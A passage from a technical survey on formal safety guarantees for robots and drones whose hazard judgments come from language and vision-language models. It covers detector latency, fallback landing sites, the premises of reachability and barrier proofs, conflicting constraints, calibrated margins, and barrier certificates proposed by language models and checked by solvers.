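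The real drone had to land on a red box. When another drone was on that box, it went to a blue box instead, and when both were occupied, it flew to a holding zone. It slowed down for a keyboard on the floor, which was new but harmless, until it received the language model's instruction to continue. The drone jumped slightly above the blue box, partly because the motion model left out the air cushion near the ground, so the assumption that the motion model was exact didn't quite hold.

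Sinha and colleagues also tested the detector on images from a driving simulator, but they didn't connect it to a car's controls. The anomalies included a stop sign pictured on a billboard and a truck carrying traffic lights.

| Detector | Anomalies flagged | Normal images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MPNet, from object lists | 69% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B, from object lists | 95% | 5% |
| CLIP, from images | 86% | 5% |
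| GPT-4V with written reasoning | 89% | 10% |

MPNet, the model that ran quickly enough on the drone's computer, missed almost a third of the anomalies. Mistral missed far fewer but took 0.32 s per scene, compared with 0.03 s for MPNet. The results in the first two rows also depend on object lists that the researchers had corrected by hand. With OWL-ViT's own lists, Mistral's average accuracy fell from 94% to 70%, because the detector often misread the simulator's graphics.

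### When the reply is late, the alarm is silent or no region fits

The published algorithm has no rule for a reply that takes longer than *K*, and Sinha and colleagues leave this case to future work. A default choice would probably keep the robot under control. Every branch of the tree is still feasible when the time runs out, so the controller could, for example, commit to hovering and ignore the late reply. The robot might end up in an unsuitable region, but it would not be stranded between regions. *Steins;Gate Drive* (2026) has such a rule for simulated driving. Each decision from its language model carries an expiry time and conditions under which it stays valid. If the time runs out or a condition fails, a conventional controller takes over and the program requests a new decision.

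Engineers could also choose a larger *K*, but this lengthens the trunk and leaves less time to reach a region after the branches separate. The robot then has to fly more slowly after each alarm or plan further ahead.

A missed alarm is more serious, because the language model never receives a query. The robot still has a feasible recovery plan, but nothing triggers it. The alarm can miss a hazard that OWL-ViT overlooks or one that is familiar. If a robot has often carried cups of water past laptops without spilling any, the scene counts as normal based on its records. The theorem's guarantee starts at the alarm, so it doesn't cover alarms that are missed or come too late.

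A more sensitive threshold would catch more hazards but also cause more interruptions. At ten checks a second, a false-alarm rate of 5% gives one false alarm every two seconds on average. When Sinha and colleagues removed the test routes from the driving records, Mistral's false-alarm rate rose to 19% and CLIP's to 57%. A car with such a detector would spend much of its time on a new road waiting for replies.

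There may also be no suitable region. The proof guarantees only one reachable region, and that region could be a field full of people. In the simulations, the controller tried different combinations of at least two regions and kept the combination that interfered least with the task, so the language model chose from a list made for efficiency. The plan doesn't account for dangers that appear on the way to a region or inside it.

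### FORTRESS: preparing the fallback in advance

Several of the same researchers address this last problem in a later system, FORTRESS, which does the slow reasoning before the alarm (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025, *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*). While a drone is flying normally, a VLM called Molmo receives a request such as "point to empty, horizontal building roofs". The program converts the points Molmo marks into positions in space and stores them as possible landing sites. Another model lists general kinds of failure, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature". People still have to write the general strategy, in this case landing on a roof, but no longer have to mark particular roofs.

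After an alarm, the program needs to know which places are dangerous, and it can't wait for a language model to judge each one. It therefore describes the objects near each place in words, and compares the embedding of this description with the embedding of each kind of failure φ. The result can be written as a margin function:

h = D − Δ

Here *D* is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two embeddings, and Δ is a threshold that *D* exceeds for most descriptions of safe scenes. Suppose Δ is 0.30 because 95% of the safe descriptions are at least that far from "Worker Injury". If "person on a ladder" has a distance of 0.22, its margin is −0.08, and the planner must keep the robot away. On a building site, the system classed a person and a ladder as safe separately but flagged a person standing on a ladder.

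The planner searches for a path to a stored site that keeps all these margins, and the margin for collisions, from becoming negative. If it finds none, it tries another site. These are the average times on the drone:

| Step | When | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Find landing sites with Molmo | before the alarm | 5.8 s |
| List kinds of failure | before the alarm | 3.7–15.7 s |
| Set the thresholds | before the alarm | 3.9–5.4 s |
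| Check for semantic hazards | after the alarm | 0.01 s |
| Plan a path | after the alarm | 1.3 s |

With preparation, the robot doesn't need to query the language model during an emergency, but planning still takes more than a second. At 1 m/s, this delay would increase the distance the cart needs from 1 m to 2.3 m. AESOP reserves time for such a delay in its controller, but Ganai and colleagues don't, so a robot that can't hover or stop could lose its escape route while the planner is searching.

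The embeddings are much faster than asking a reasoning model, but they can miss more hazards. On data from a four-legged robot at the building site, the best embedding model recognized 82% of the unsafe descriptions and 98% of the safe ones. OpenAI's o4-mini recognized all the unsafe descriptions but only 70% of the safe ones, and took 2.7 s per answer. The other two embedding models recognized only 59% and 51% of the unsafe descriptions. One of them had been the best on descriptions of boat trips, with 97%, so engineers would need examples of hazards from the robot's own surroundings to choose a model.

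In a simulated city, FORTRESS found and carried out safe landings more than 90% of the time. A version of AESOP with the same landing sites flew to roofs with a party or a fire engine on them, because it avoided only collisions. A version of Santos and colleagues' system that used an object detector instead of a person kept 4 m away from every object and often found no path. In a single demonstration, the real drone landed on a roof garden and avoided roofs with a fire, building work or parked vehicles.

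Ganai and colleagues prove that the drone stays out of the marked regions if the planner's steps are small enough and the regions include an allowance for steering errors. The proof doesn't cover whether the embeddings mark the right regions. FORTRESS also needs a separate monitor to raise the alarm, so hazards that the monitor misses remain a problem.

### How slow are the models of 2026?

Newer models are more capable, but many are still too slow to control a vehicle directly. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, timed driving models on an RTX A6000 graphics card. Conventional learned planners took 63 to 85 ms per frame, while vision-language-action policies and world models took 0.49 to 4.1 s. A car moving at 10 m/s travels 41 m in 4.1 s. These models plan the driving instead of judging hazards for a filter, but a filter that waited for a model of this kind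 would face the same delay.

In a driving simulator, Huang and colleagues required each new plan within 500 ms and had the car repeat its last command whenever a plan was late. SimLingo, which takes about 600 ms, collided on 80 to 90% of the routes. ORION, which takes 1,020 ms, missed every deadline, and its car never left the starting point. Of three programs that let the models plan in the background, two failed before completing a route, and the third covered 7% of the distance and collided on every route.

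The harm depends on how the controller uses old information. When the researchers froze the camera image for up to 3 s but kept supplying the current speed and position, collisions hardly increased. Repeating an old command is more dangerous because its error accumulates. If the acceleration is wrong by 0.5 m/s², the car's position is off by 25 cm after 1 s and 2.25 m after 3 s. The frozen-image result doesn't mean that a late hazard judgment is harmless, because a frozen image may not show a person who has just stepped into the road.

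The researchers also drove a full-size van at up to 4 m/s on a 143 m route, with a safety driver on board. They used LTF, a conventional planner, and delayed its finished plans by different amounts.

| Added delay | Typical age of the plan in use | Distance driven in that time at 4 m/s | Trips completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.8 s | 3.2 m | 5 of 5 |
| 0.5 s | 1.6 s | 6.4 m | 3 of 3 |
| 1 s | 2.3 s | 9.4 m | 3 of 3 |
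| 2 s | 3.9 s | 15.5 m | 0 of 2 |

With a delay of 1 s, the steering was already jerky. With 2 s, the van swung from side to side and left its lane. The test covered few trips on a single route, but only the delay changed, so the delay is almost certainly the cause.

The van tests also show that a model's laboratory run time is a poor basis for choosing *K*. One model, DriveVA, took 0.95 s in the laboratory, but on the van it took 1.5 s to get from the camera image to the finished plan, because the program also had to prepare the images and publish the result. Other software slowed the models further. With the van's usual programs running, the median answer time of another model, WAM-Flow, rose from 0.9 s to 2.7 s, mostly because of three display tools. Closing those tools and the added camera's network connection brought the median down to 1.2 s.

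## What remains of the formal guarantee

If a language model recognizes a hazard too late, the robot may have no way left to avoid it, and the filter's proof no longer applies. A proof of safety only states that the robot stays safe if certain premises are true. For a filter based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, there are five:

1. Every truly harmful state is in the failure set that the filter uses.
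2. The dynamics model predicts the robot's motion to within a known error bound.
3. The robot starts outside the backward reachable tube of that failure set.
4. From every state outside the tube, the filter finds an action within the robot's limits that keeps it outside.
5. Whenever the failure set changes, the robot is also outside the tube of the new set.

The robot starts outside the tube (premise 3), and the filter has an action that should keep it outside (premise 4). Because the model's error stays within its bound (premise 2), the real robot also ends the step outside. The same argument applies to every later step, so the robot never enters the tube. The tube contains the failure set, which includes every harmful state (premise 1), so the robot does no harm. If the failure set changes, premise 5 lets the argument start again with the new set.

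*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) lists similar premises for barrier filters. The robot must be able to satisfy the barrier condition within its limits, the quadratic program must always have a solution, and the certified set must contain no failure states.

### Harms outside the failure set

Suppose part of a corridor floor is freshly varnished, and a vision-language model lists the floor as safe. The filter lets the robot drive across, and the robot ruins the varnish, even though premises 2 to 5 are true and the deduction contains no mistake.

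Premise 1 has to hold for every hazard in a scene. If errors are independent, the 99% recall of Brunke and colleagues' prompts would give only an 82% chance of a complete failure set in a kitchen with 20 hazards.

Du and Chan suggest treating a language model's error as a disturbance. If the error rarely exceeds some size, and the controller's output changes only gradually with the model's answer, the effect on the robot is usually small. They call this a design template rather than a theorem, and describe the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem. The template suits numerical errors. If a model sets a buffer of 0.9 m instead of 1 m, the robot comes at most 10 cm too close. But if the model leaves out the varnish, the filter is missing a whole region, and no disturbance bound makes up for that.

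### A wet floor changes the dynamics

Some hazards also affect how the robot moves. Suppose the cart from the first section is 1.5 m from a staircase and rolling towards it at 1 m/s. With a braking limit of 0.5 m/s², it can stop in 1 m, so its value is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 m. If the floor is wet and the real limit is 0.25 m/s², the cart needs 2 m to stop, and its value is −0.5 m. The staircase is where the map shows it, so the failure set is still correct, but the cart can no longer stop before reaching the stairs.

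*Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (2022) presents reachable sets that depend on such conditions, so a program can update them quickly. For the cart, the braking limit would become an input to the value function. A language model that recognizes the wet floor could then supply a lower limit, but the proof would depend on that number.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, allow for uncertainty about the dynamics. In their simulations, a car has to stay in its lane on a road whose friction it doesn't know. A language model turns the user's instructions into a safe set and settings for an estimator, which updates its belief about the friction during the drive. From this belief, a program calculates the probability *p* that the car will stay in the safe set over a fixed period.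 With time steps of one unit, the controller may choose only actions for which

expected p at the next step ≥ p − a(p − (1 − ε))

where ε is the permitted risk and *a* lies between 0 and 1. This is the discrete barrier condition, applied to a probability instead of a distance. If *p* is 0.96, ε is 0.1 and *a* is 0.5, the expected probability may fall to 0.93 in one step. It can never fall below 0.9, provided that *p* starts above 0.9 and the controller always finds an action that satisfies the condition.

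This theorem depends on the language model in two ways. The probability refers to the safe set that the model wrote, so if the model makes the lane half a metre too wide, the car can count as safe with two wheels on the verge. The probability also depends on the estimator's belief. If the model's settings lead the estimator to assign a high probability to a dry road when the road is icy, *p* can be 0.95 while the true probability is much lower, until measurements correct the belief. Wang and colleagues' system also returns recorded data to the language model so that it can correct wrong information, but the corrections apply only to later runs.

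### New constraints while the robot is moving

A robot at rest is usually outside the tube, so premise 3 is easy to satisfy at the start. Premise 5 is harder because the robot has to satisfy the same condition after every update. In the textbook section *The region of inevitable collision*, LaValle gives the example of a vehicle 2 m from a wall and moving at 100 km/h, which will hit the wall whatever it does. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² would need 48 m to stop. If the wall is missing from the map until the car is 2 m away, the update moves the car from outside the tube to 46 m inside it, although nothing about the car or the wall has changed.

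LaValle also notes that at low speeds, the region of inevitable collision is almost the same as the obstacle. Most of the robots in the preceding sections are slow, so this failure is less likely in their tests than on a road.

If the program removes a hazard, every plan that was safe before is still safe. If a hazard moves at a known speed, a barrier filter can include that movement in its condition. But when a model identifies a new hazard, the barrier's value jumps, and the condition on its rate of change doesn't cover the jump, so the program has to check separately whether the robot is still in the safe set.

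Robotics has a standard precaution for unseen obstacles. Fraichard and Asama, who introduced the concept of *Inevitable collision states*, applied it to robots in partly unknown surroundings, which must always be able to avoid an obstacle that appears unexpectedly. Bajcsy and colleagues' robot does this by treating all unseen space as forbidden, which is possible because a robot can compute which space is unseen from its sensor's range and line of sight. The precaution doesn't work for semantic hazards, because a model can reclassify floor that the robot has already seen. If the model misses a wet-floor sign in three images and detects it in the fourth, the forbidden region may appear right in front of the robot.

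Derajić states the corresponding requirement for sensors, which is that the robot must always be outside the tube of the hazards it has not yet observed. Whether the robot meets this requirement depends on its speed, the sensor's range and the time between updates. CORE makes a similar assumption about its updates. But meeting this requirement isn't sufficient, because a robot may be able to avoid either the new hazards or the old ones, but not both.

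### Two hazards, each avoidable alone

Suppose a small fixed-wing drone flies at 10 m/s and can't stop, but can move sideways at up to 5 m/s. A narrow strip of ground crosses its path 40 m ahead, with a crowd on the left and a bonfire on the right. Each is 30 m wide, and they meet on the drone's line of flight. The drone must not fly over either. It will reach the strip in 4 seconds, so it can move at most 20 m to the side, which isn't enough to get around either one.

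Let the margin be 1 in harmless states and −1 above a hazard. The table shows the lowest margin along three possible paths. The value in the last row is the best result in each column.

| Path | Crowd only | Bonfire only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully left | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Straight on | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Fully right | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Value | 1 | 1 | −1 |

If only the crowd were there, the drone could pass on the right, and if only the bonfire were there, it could pass on the left. Both separate values are 1, so their minimum is also 1, but the true value for the pair is −1. In general,

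V(both) ≤ min{ V(crowd), V(bonfire) }

because a path that avoids both hazards also avoids each one, while the best paths for the separate hazards may lead in opposite directions. To avoid both, the drone needed to start turning 60 m before the strip.

A program that stored one value function per hazard and took the minimum would therefore classify the drone as safe. In *Computing unions of inevitable collision states and increasing safety to unexpected obstacles*, Althoff, Brand and colleagues (2011) point out that programs can't calculate inevitable collision states separately for each obstacle, so they have to start again when another object appears. Their method reduces the work by adding obstacles one after another. The filters from Santos and colleagues and from Feng and colleagues avoid the error because they combine all the hazards before calculating a value.

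### Constraints with no common solution

Barrier filters often have one constraint per object, so the same conflict can leave the quadratic program without a solution. Let *y* be the drone's distance to the right of its original line of flight, *t* the time until it reaches the strip, and *u* its sideways speed, with positive values to the right. Two barriers describe how much room the drone still has to pass each hazard on its inner side:

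b(crowd) = y + 5t

b(bonfire) = −y + 5t

Each barrier is valid on its own, because turning away at full speed keeps its value from falling. With γ = 1, the barrier conditions become u ≥ 5 − b(crowd) and u ≤ b(bonfire) − 5. The table shows what these conditions require if the drone has flown straight so far.

| Time left | Crowd | Bonfire | Permitted sideways speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | u ≥ −15 | u ≤ 15 | anything up to 5 m/s either way |
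| 1.5 s | u ≥ −2.5 | u ≤ 2.5 | up to 2.5 m/s either way |
| 1 s | u ≥ 0 | u ≤ 0 | zero |
| 0.5 s | u ≥ 2.5 | u ≤ −2.5 | none |

The filter runs out of permitted actions during the last second, but by then the drone has been unable to avoid flying over a hazard for three seconds.

*Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames, 2025) gives an exact test for whether such constraints share a solution. With each constraint written as c + d·u ≥ 0, they are compatible if every choice of nonnegative weights that makes the weighted sum of the *d* terms zero also makes the weighted sum of the *c* terms at least zero. For the drone, the *d* terms are 1 and −1, so they cancel when the weights are equal. Both *c* terms are 5t − 5, so their sum is nonnegative only when *t* is at least 1 second, as in the table.

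The test covers only the present moment. With 4 seconds left, the constraints pass the test, although the drone can't avoid both hazards. The test also leaves out limits on the robot's actions. Cohen and colleagues observe that most results on barrier functions cover only a single constraint. They prove that several constraints are always compatible in one class of problems, where certain outputs must each stay between an upper and a lower limit. Their proof also assumes no limits on the actions. *Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems* (2022) includes those limits and describes compatibility as difficult to check in general.

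A robot that can stop instantly, like CORE's, avoids such conflicts by standing still, provided it is outside the forbidden regions. For faster robots, a language model can make the problem worse by adding many constraints, some of them unnecessary, in combinations that no engineer has checked.

### Larger margins and softer constraints

The simplest repair for an uncertain failure set is to enlarge it. If a detector may misplace a puddle by 30 cm, a 30 cm margin makes premise 1 true again for that puddle. But in a corridor 2 m wide with an 80 cm puddle along one wall, the margin reduces the free width from 120 to 90 cm. A wide enough margin would close the corridor, and no margin around the puddle protects a patch of varnish that the model has overlooked.

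When the constraints have no common solution, engineers often relax them. Derajić's filters add a slack variable ς, the amount by which an action may violate the barrier condition, and minimize

½‖u − uₙ‖² + ρς²

where *uₙ* is the nominal action and ρ sets the penalty for a violation. The relaxed program always has a solution, but the proof of safety applies only while the slack is zero. The penalty generally permits a small violation even when the robot could have obeyed the constraint. For example, if the nominal speed is 0 and the constraint requires at least 1 m/s, the relaxed filter chooses 2ρ/(1 + 2ρ). With ρ = 10, that is 0.95 m/s.

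For the drone with half a second left, the result depends on the weights. If each constraint has its own slack and the weights are equal, the filter sets the sideways speed to zero, and the drone keeps flying straight along the line where the crowd and the bonfire meet. With a weight of 100 for the crowd and 1 for the bonfire, it moves right at about 2.4 m/s and passes over the bonfire. Relaxation therefore requires someone to decide which harm is worse. A language model's grades could supply the weights, but this would add another judgment the proof doesn't cover.

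### Calibrating the detector

Conformal prediction offers a way to choose a margin from data. Suppose engineers test a detector in nine rooms and measure how far they would have to enlarge its boxes in each room to cover every obstacle completely. The results, in order, are 4, 6, 7, 9, 11, 12, 15, 22 and 40 cm. For *N* rooms and a permitted failure rate ε, the method selects the result in position

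k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

With nine rooms and ε = 0.2, this is the eighth-smallest result, 22 cm. If the engineers enlarge every box by 22 cm, they will cover all the obstacles in a new room with a probability of at least 80%. If the new room comes from the same source as the other nine, it is equally likely to take any place when we rank all ten by the enlargement they need. It needs more than 22 cm only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which happens at most two times in ten.

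A stricter target requires a larger margin or more data. For 90%, the engineers would need a margin equal to the ninth result, 40 cm. For 95%, the formula requires a tenth result, but there are only nine, so no finite margin is enough and they would have to test at least 19 rooms.

*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to a four-legged robot that had to walk between chairs. The 3DETR detector drew boxes around the chairs. A calibrated detector can still fail once the robot uses it, because the wider boxes change the robot's route and the robot then sees the chairs from new positions. Dixit and colleagues therefore measured, for each simulated room, the largest margin needed across a fixed set of positions that any planner could use.

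For a safety rate of 85%, the margin was 73 cm on each side of a box, compared with 2 cm for a method that averaged over positions. A 73 cm margin would leave 47 cm of free width in the corridor with the puddle. To recover some of the space, the robot combines its views as it walks and treats a place as occupied only if the enlarged boxes from every view so far include it. This is valid because the calibration covers all the positions at once, so in at least 85% of rooms, the enlarged boxes from every view contain the chairs completely.

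In 100 new simulated rooms, the robot had no collisions, though it reached its goal slightly less often than robots with less cautious detectors. In 30 real rooms, it stayed safe in 90% of trials, but with the 2 cm margin it collided in half of them.

The 85% guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the real rooms, because Dixit and colleagues calibrated the detector in simulation. The argument about ranks holds only if the new room comes from the same distribution as the calibration rooms. If the nine rooms in the example are offices, and the robot then moves to homes with glass tables where the detector always needs at least 50 cm, the 22 cm margin is too small in every home, and the calculation wouldn't reveal the problem. The real trials support the margin, but there were only 30, so the true safety rate could be as low as 74%.

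A user can cause the same mismatch by naming a new kind of object, as in the moka pot example. Calibration also needs a correct answer for every room. For chairs, that answer can be measured, but whether the floor under a ladder counts as a hazard is a judgment. If the people who label the rooms forget the ladder, a model that also forgets it gets a perfect score. Dixit and colleagues assume stationary obstacles and leave uncertainty about what the objects are to future work.

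### What a solver can check

Language models can also help find barrier certificates, and a program can check their answers. A barrier certificate is a function that proves a system never reaches an unsafe set. It must have one sign at every starting state and the opposite sign at every unsafe state, and the system's motion must never cross the boundary between them. Finding such a function is difficult, but checking it only involves inequalities.

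*BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) gave language models 100 such problems, 68 of which also required a controller. After a model proposes a certificate, a program tests it at 5,000 points. If the certificate passes, a solver either finds a state that violates one of the conditions or proves that none exists. The model receives any violations and tries again. It also gets solved examples of similar problems.

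*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds Lean, a proof assistant that checks each step of a mathematical proof, for conditions the solvers can't settle. Its benchmark has 105 problems, some of which concern stability rather than safety.

| Work | Method | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Taheri and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, one prompt | 41 of 100 |
| Taheri and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, full system | 90 of 100 |
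| Taheri and colleagues | GPT-4o, one prompt | 17 of 100 |
| Taheri and colleagues | GPT-4o, full system | 46 of 100 |
| Cao and colleagues | One proposal, no feedback | 63 of 105 |
| Cao and colleagues | Full system | 81 of 105 |

Cao and colleagues also verified eight of the ten problems that Taheri and colleagues had left unsolved. In this role, an unreliable model's wrong answers only waste time, because the checker rejects them.

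In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, a system with two state variables starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The language model proposed a controller and the function 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is positive inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Solvers confirmed that the controller respects its limits, that the starting states lie inside the circle, and that the unsafe disc lies outside it. They couldn't determine whether the system always stays inside the circle, because its equations of motion include a cosine. On the third attempt, Lean accepted a proof that it does.

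The unsafe disc comes from the problem statement. If the real hazard were at (0.8, 0), it would lie inside the circle, where the certificate allows the system to go. The proof would still be correct, and Lean would still accept it.

A proposed failure set can't be checked in this way. To verify that a list of hazards is complete, a solver would need a formula for everything that counts as harm, and that formula would itself be a failure set that somebody had to write. Software can still reject some unusable proposals, such as those with a negative buffer, a forbidden region that covers the robot's goal, or a tube that already contains the robot. A set that passes these checks may still leave out a hazard.

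### Evidence for a failure set

Conventional filters have the same gap, because no theorem shows that an engineer's list of forbidden states is complete. Engineers rely on reviews and tests instead. These methods can also provide evidence that a language model's failure set is correct, but they can't prove it.

Human reviewers can catch needless constraints more easily than missing ones. If Brunke and colleagues' model returns nine constraints after the 192 questions about a crowded table, a person can read them in a minute and delete the needless ones. To find a missing constraint, the person has to think of it unaided or go through the other 183 answers. Review also takes time, so a person can approve a list before a robot arm starts work, but not the new rules that CORE's model writes every few seconds.

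Templates like those in Obi and colleagues' SafeGate can reveal some omissions, but only if the language model lists the hazard.

Testing can quantify the remaining risk. If a model finds all of 299 hazards sampled independently from those in the robot's working environment, engineers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such hazards. If it misses one, they need about 473 hazards for the same assurance. The result holds for the tested model and prompt, so changing either requires a new test.
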